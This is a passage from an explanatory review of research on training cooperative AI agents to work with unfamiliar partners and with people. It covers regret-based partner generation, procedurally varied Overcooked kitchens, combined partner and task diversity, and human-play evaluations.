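Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, therefore choose partners by what the agent still has to learn. They use a quantity called regret:

regret = best possible score with this partner − the agent's score with this partner.

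If an agent scores 18 with a partner who could help it earn 20, the regret is 2. If it scores 4 with a partner who could help it earn 14, the regret is 10, and it has much more to learn from the second partner. ROTATE repeatedly creates a new partner with whom the agent has high regret and adds it to a collection. It then trains the agent with partners drawn at random from the collection, so that the agent doesn't lose its ability to work with earlier ones.

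Training practice partners only to maximize regret can produce saboteurs. A robot chef, for example, might cook well with one particular partner but shut down for good whenever anyone else comes too close. Regret is high because the chef could have earned a lot with the right partner, but the agent can do nothing once the chef has shut down. To prevent this, ROTATE also rewards the practice partner for staying useful in the situations the agent actually gets into. In a small game with an explicit option to sabotage the team, partners trained only to maximize regret almost always chose sabotage in more than a third of possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

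Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods in five Overcooked kitchens and a food-gathering game, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners in each. ROTATE had the best average in five of the six settings. The exception was a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone.

In one kitchen, agents did best with strangers after practicing with moderately cooperative partners, but in the food-gathering game, the more cooperative the practice partners were, the better the agents did.

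The choice of test partners also affects such comparisons. Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with test partners that had learned by ordinary self-play, probably because those partners resembled the ones it had practiced with.

### One partner in billions of kitchens

Researchers can change the task instead of the partner. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that practiced only with a copy of itself, but in new Overcooked kitchens that a program kept generating, with billions of possible layouts.

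Changing the kitchen layout during training can help an agent work with new partners. An agent that always works in one kitchen can learn a routine such as "go to the third square from the left", which is useless to a partner with a different routine. When the layout keeps changing, the agent has to learn more general skills, such as cooking onions and keeping out of the other cook's way.

Across the five standard kitchens, these agents did better with partners from other training runs than agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play did, even though only the Fictitious Co-Play agents had practiced in those kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero.

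Jha and colleagues also gave some of their agents extra practice in a single kitchen, adding about 3 percent to their training. These agents did better with new partners in that kitchen but worse in unfamiliar kitchens. Even this small amount of specialized practice produced the trade-off between performance now and flexibility later.

### Varying partners and tasks together

Jha and colleagues' first attempt to combine varied partners with varied tasks failed badly, although the combination should help more than either alone if both help. They made the practice partner act partly at random while the kitchens also kept changing, and the average score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suggest that the agent needed a larger network and more training to handle so much variation.

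A method from November 2026 works much better. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) first trained six partners separately, each in many different kitchens, and saved copies of each from early, middle and late in training, as in Fictitious Co-Play. A new agent then practiced with all these copies in many kitchens. It also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do.

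They first tested this approach in a simpler game, where two agents must go to the same one of two places. The table shows how agents did with unfamiliar partners when the two places were also in new positions.

| Training method | Varied partners | Varied tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | No | No | Failed |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Yes | No | Failed |
| Jha and colleagues' method | No | Yes | About half the combined method's score |
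| Combined method | Yes | Yes | Best |

Varied tasks were necessary here, but they did not stop agents from developing private conventions. Two agents can each learn to find the goals anywhere and still disagree about which one to go to. The combined method also did best in Overcooked, in both the five standard kitchens and 100 new ones.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the varied partners. The combined method added the prediction exercise, which Jha and colleagues' method lacked, and removing it clearly lowered the scores. The combined method also used seven times as much practice as training a single agent, because the six partners and the new agent trained for three billion steps each. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because by Zhang and colleagues' own measure, their practice partners were on average slightly less varied than those of three older methods that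 did worse.

The trained agent adjusted to its partner's skill. In one kitchen with two pots, an agent carrying an onion usually put it in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, because the partner would probably help fill that pot. With a clumsy partner, it tended to walk to the other pot and add the last onion it needed, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

### Do simulated partners prepare an agent for people?

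These practice partners help agents work with people, although none of the partners was human. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people each play with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. Agents trained with the combined method scored significantly higher than the others, and people rated them more adaptable and less frustrating.

But cross-play scores again did not reliably predict results with people. Jha and colleagues' agents had better cross-play scores than E3T, a method that trains an agent with a partly random copy of itself and teaches it to predict its partner's actions. In tests with 80 people, E3T scored higher. The cross-play scores cover five kitchens and the human scores only two, which may partly explain the reversal. People still preferred Jha and colleagues' agents, which bumped into them less often. Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T in their comparison, so the combined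 method has not been shown to beat the agent that had scored best with people.

Practice partners could also be more like people. Self-play agents see the whole kitchen and react instantly, while people overlook things and need time to respond. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds human limits on perception and movement into the simulated partners. These partners behave within a similar range to real players but vary less. A planned experiment with people will test whether practicing with these partners helps, and whether cross-play scores rank agents in the same order as scores with people.

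The evidence that varied practice helps with new partners is stronger for AI agents than for people. Teamwork training helps people, but few studies have measured whether the benefit carries over to new teammates. Varied practice is also easier to provide for agents, because a developer can generate thousands of partners and settings, while an airline can't give a trainee a thousand captains to fly with. Such practice has repeatedly helped agents work with unfamiliar partners, including people, though nearly all of the evidence comes from simple games in which the agents can't talk.

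Language models may not need such practice for every game. Chirra and colleagues' best models wrote programs for Overcooked V2 that worked well with strangers without this practice, perhaps because training on human writing had already given the models some of what practice partners are meant to provide. Zhang and colleagues did not test programs of this kind, so we don't yet know which approach produces the better partner for a person.
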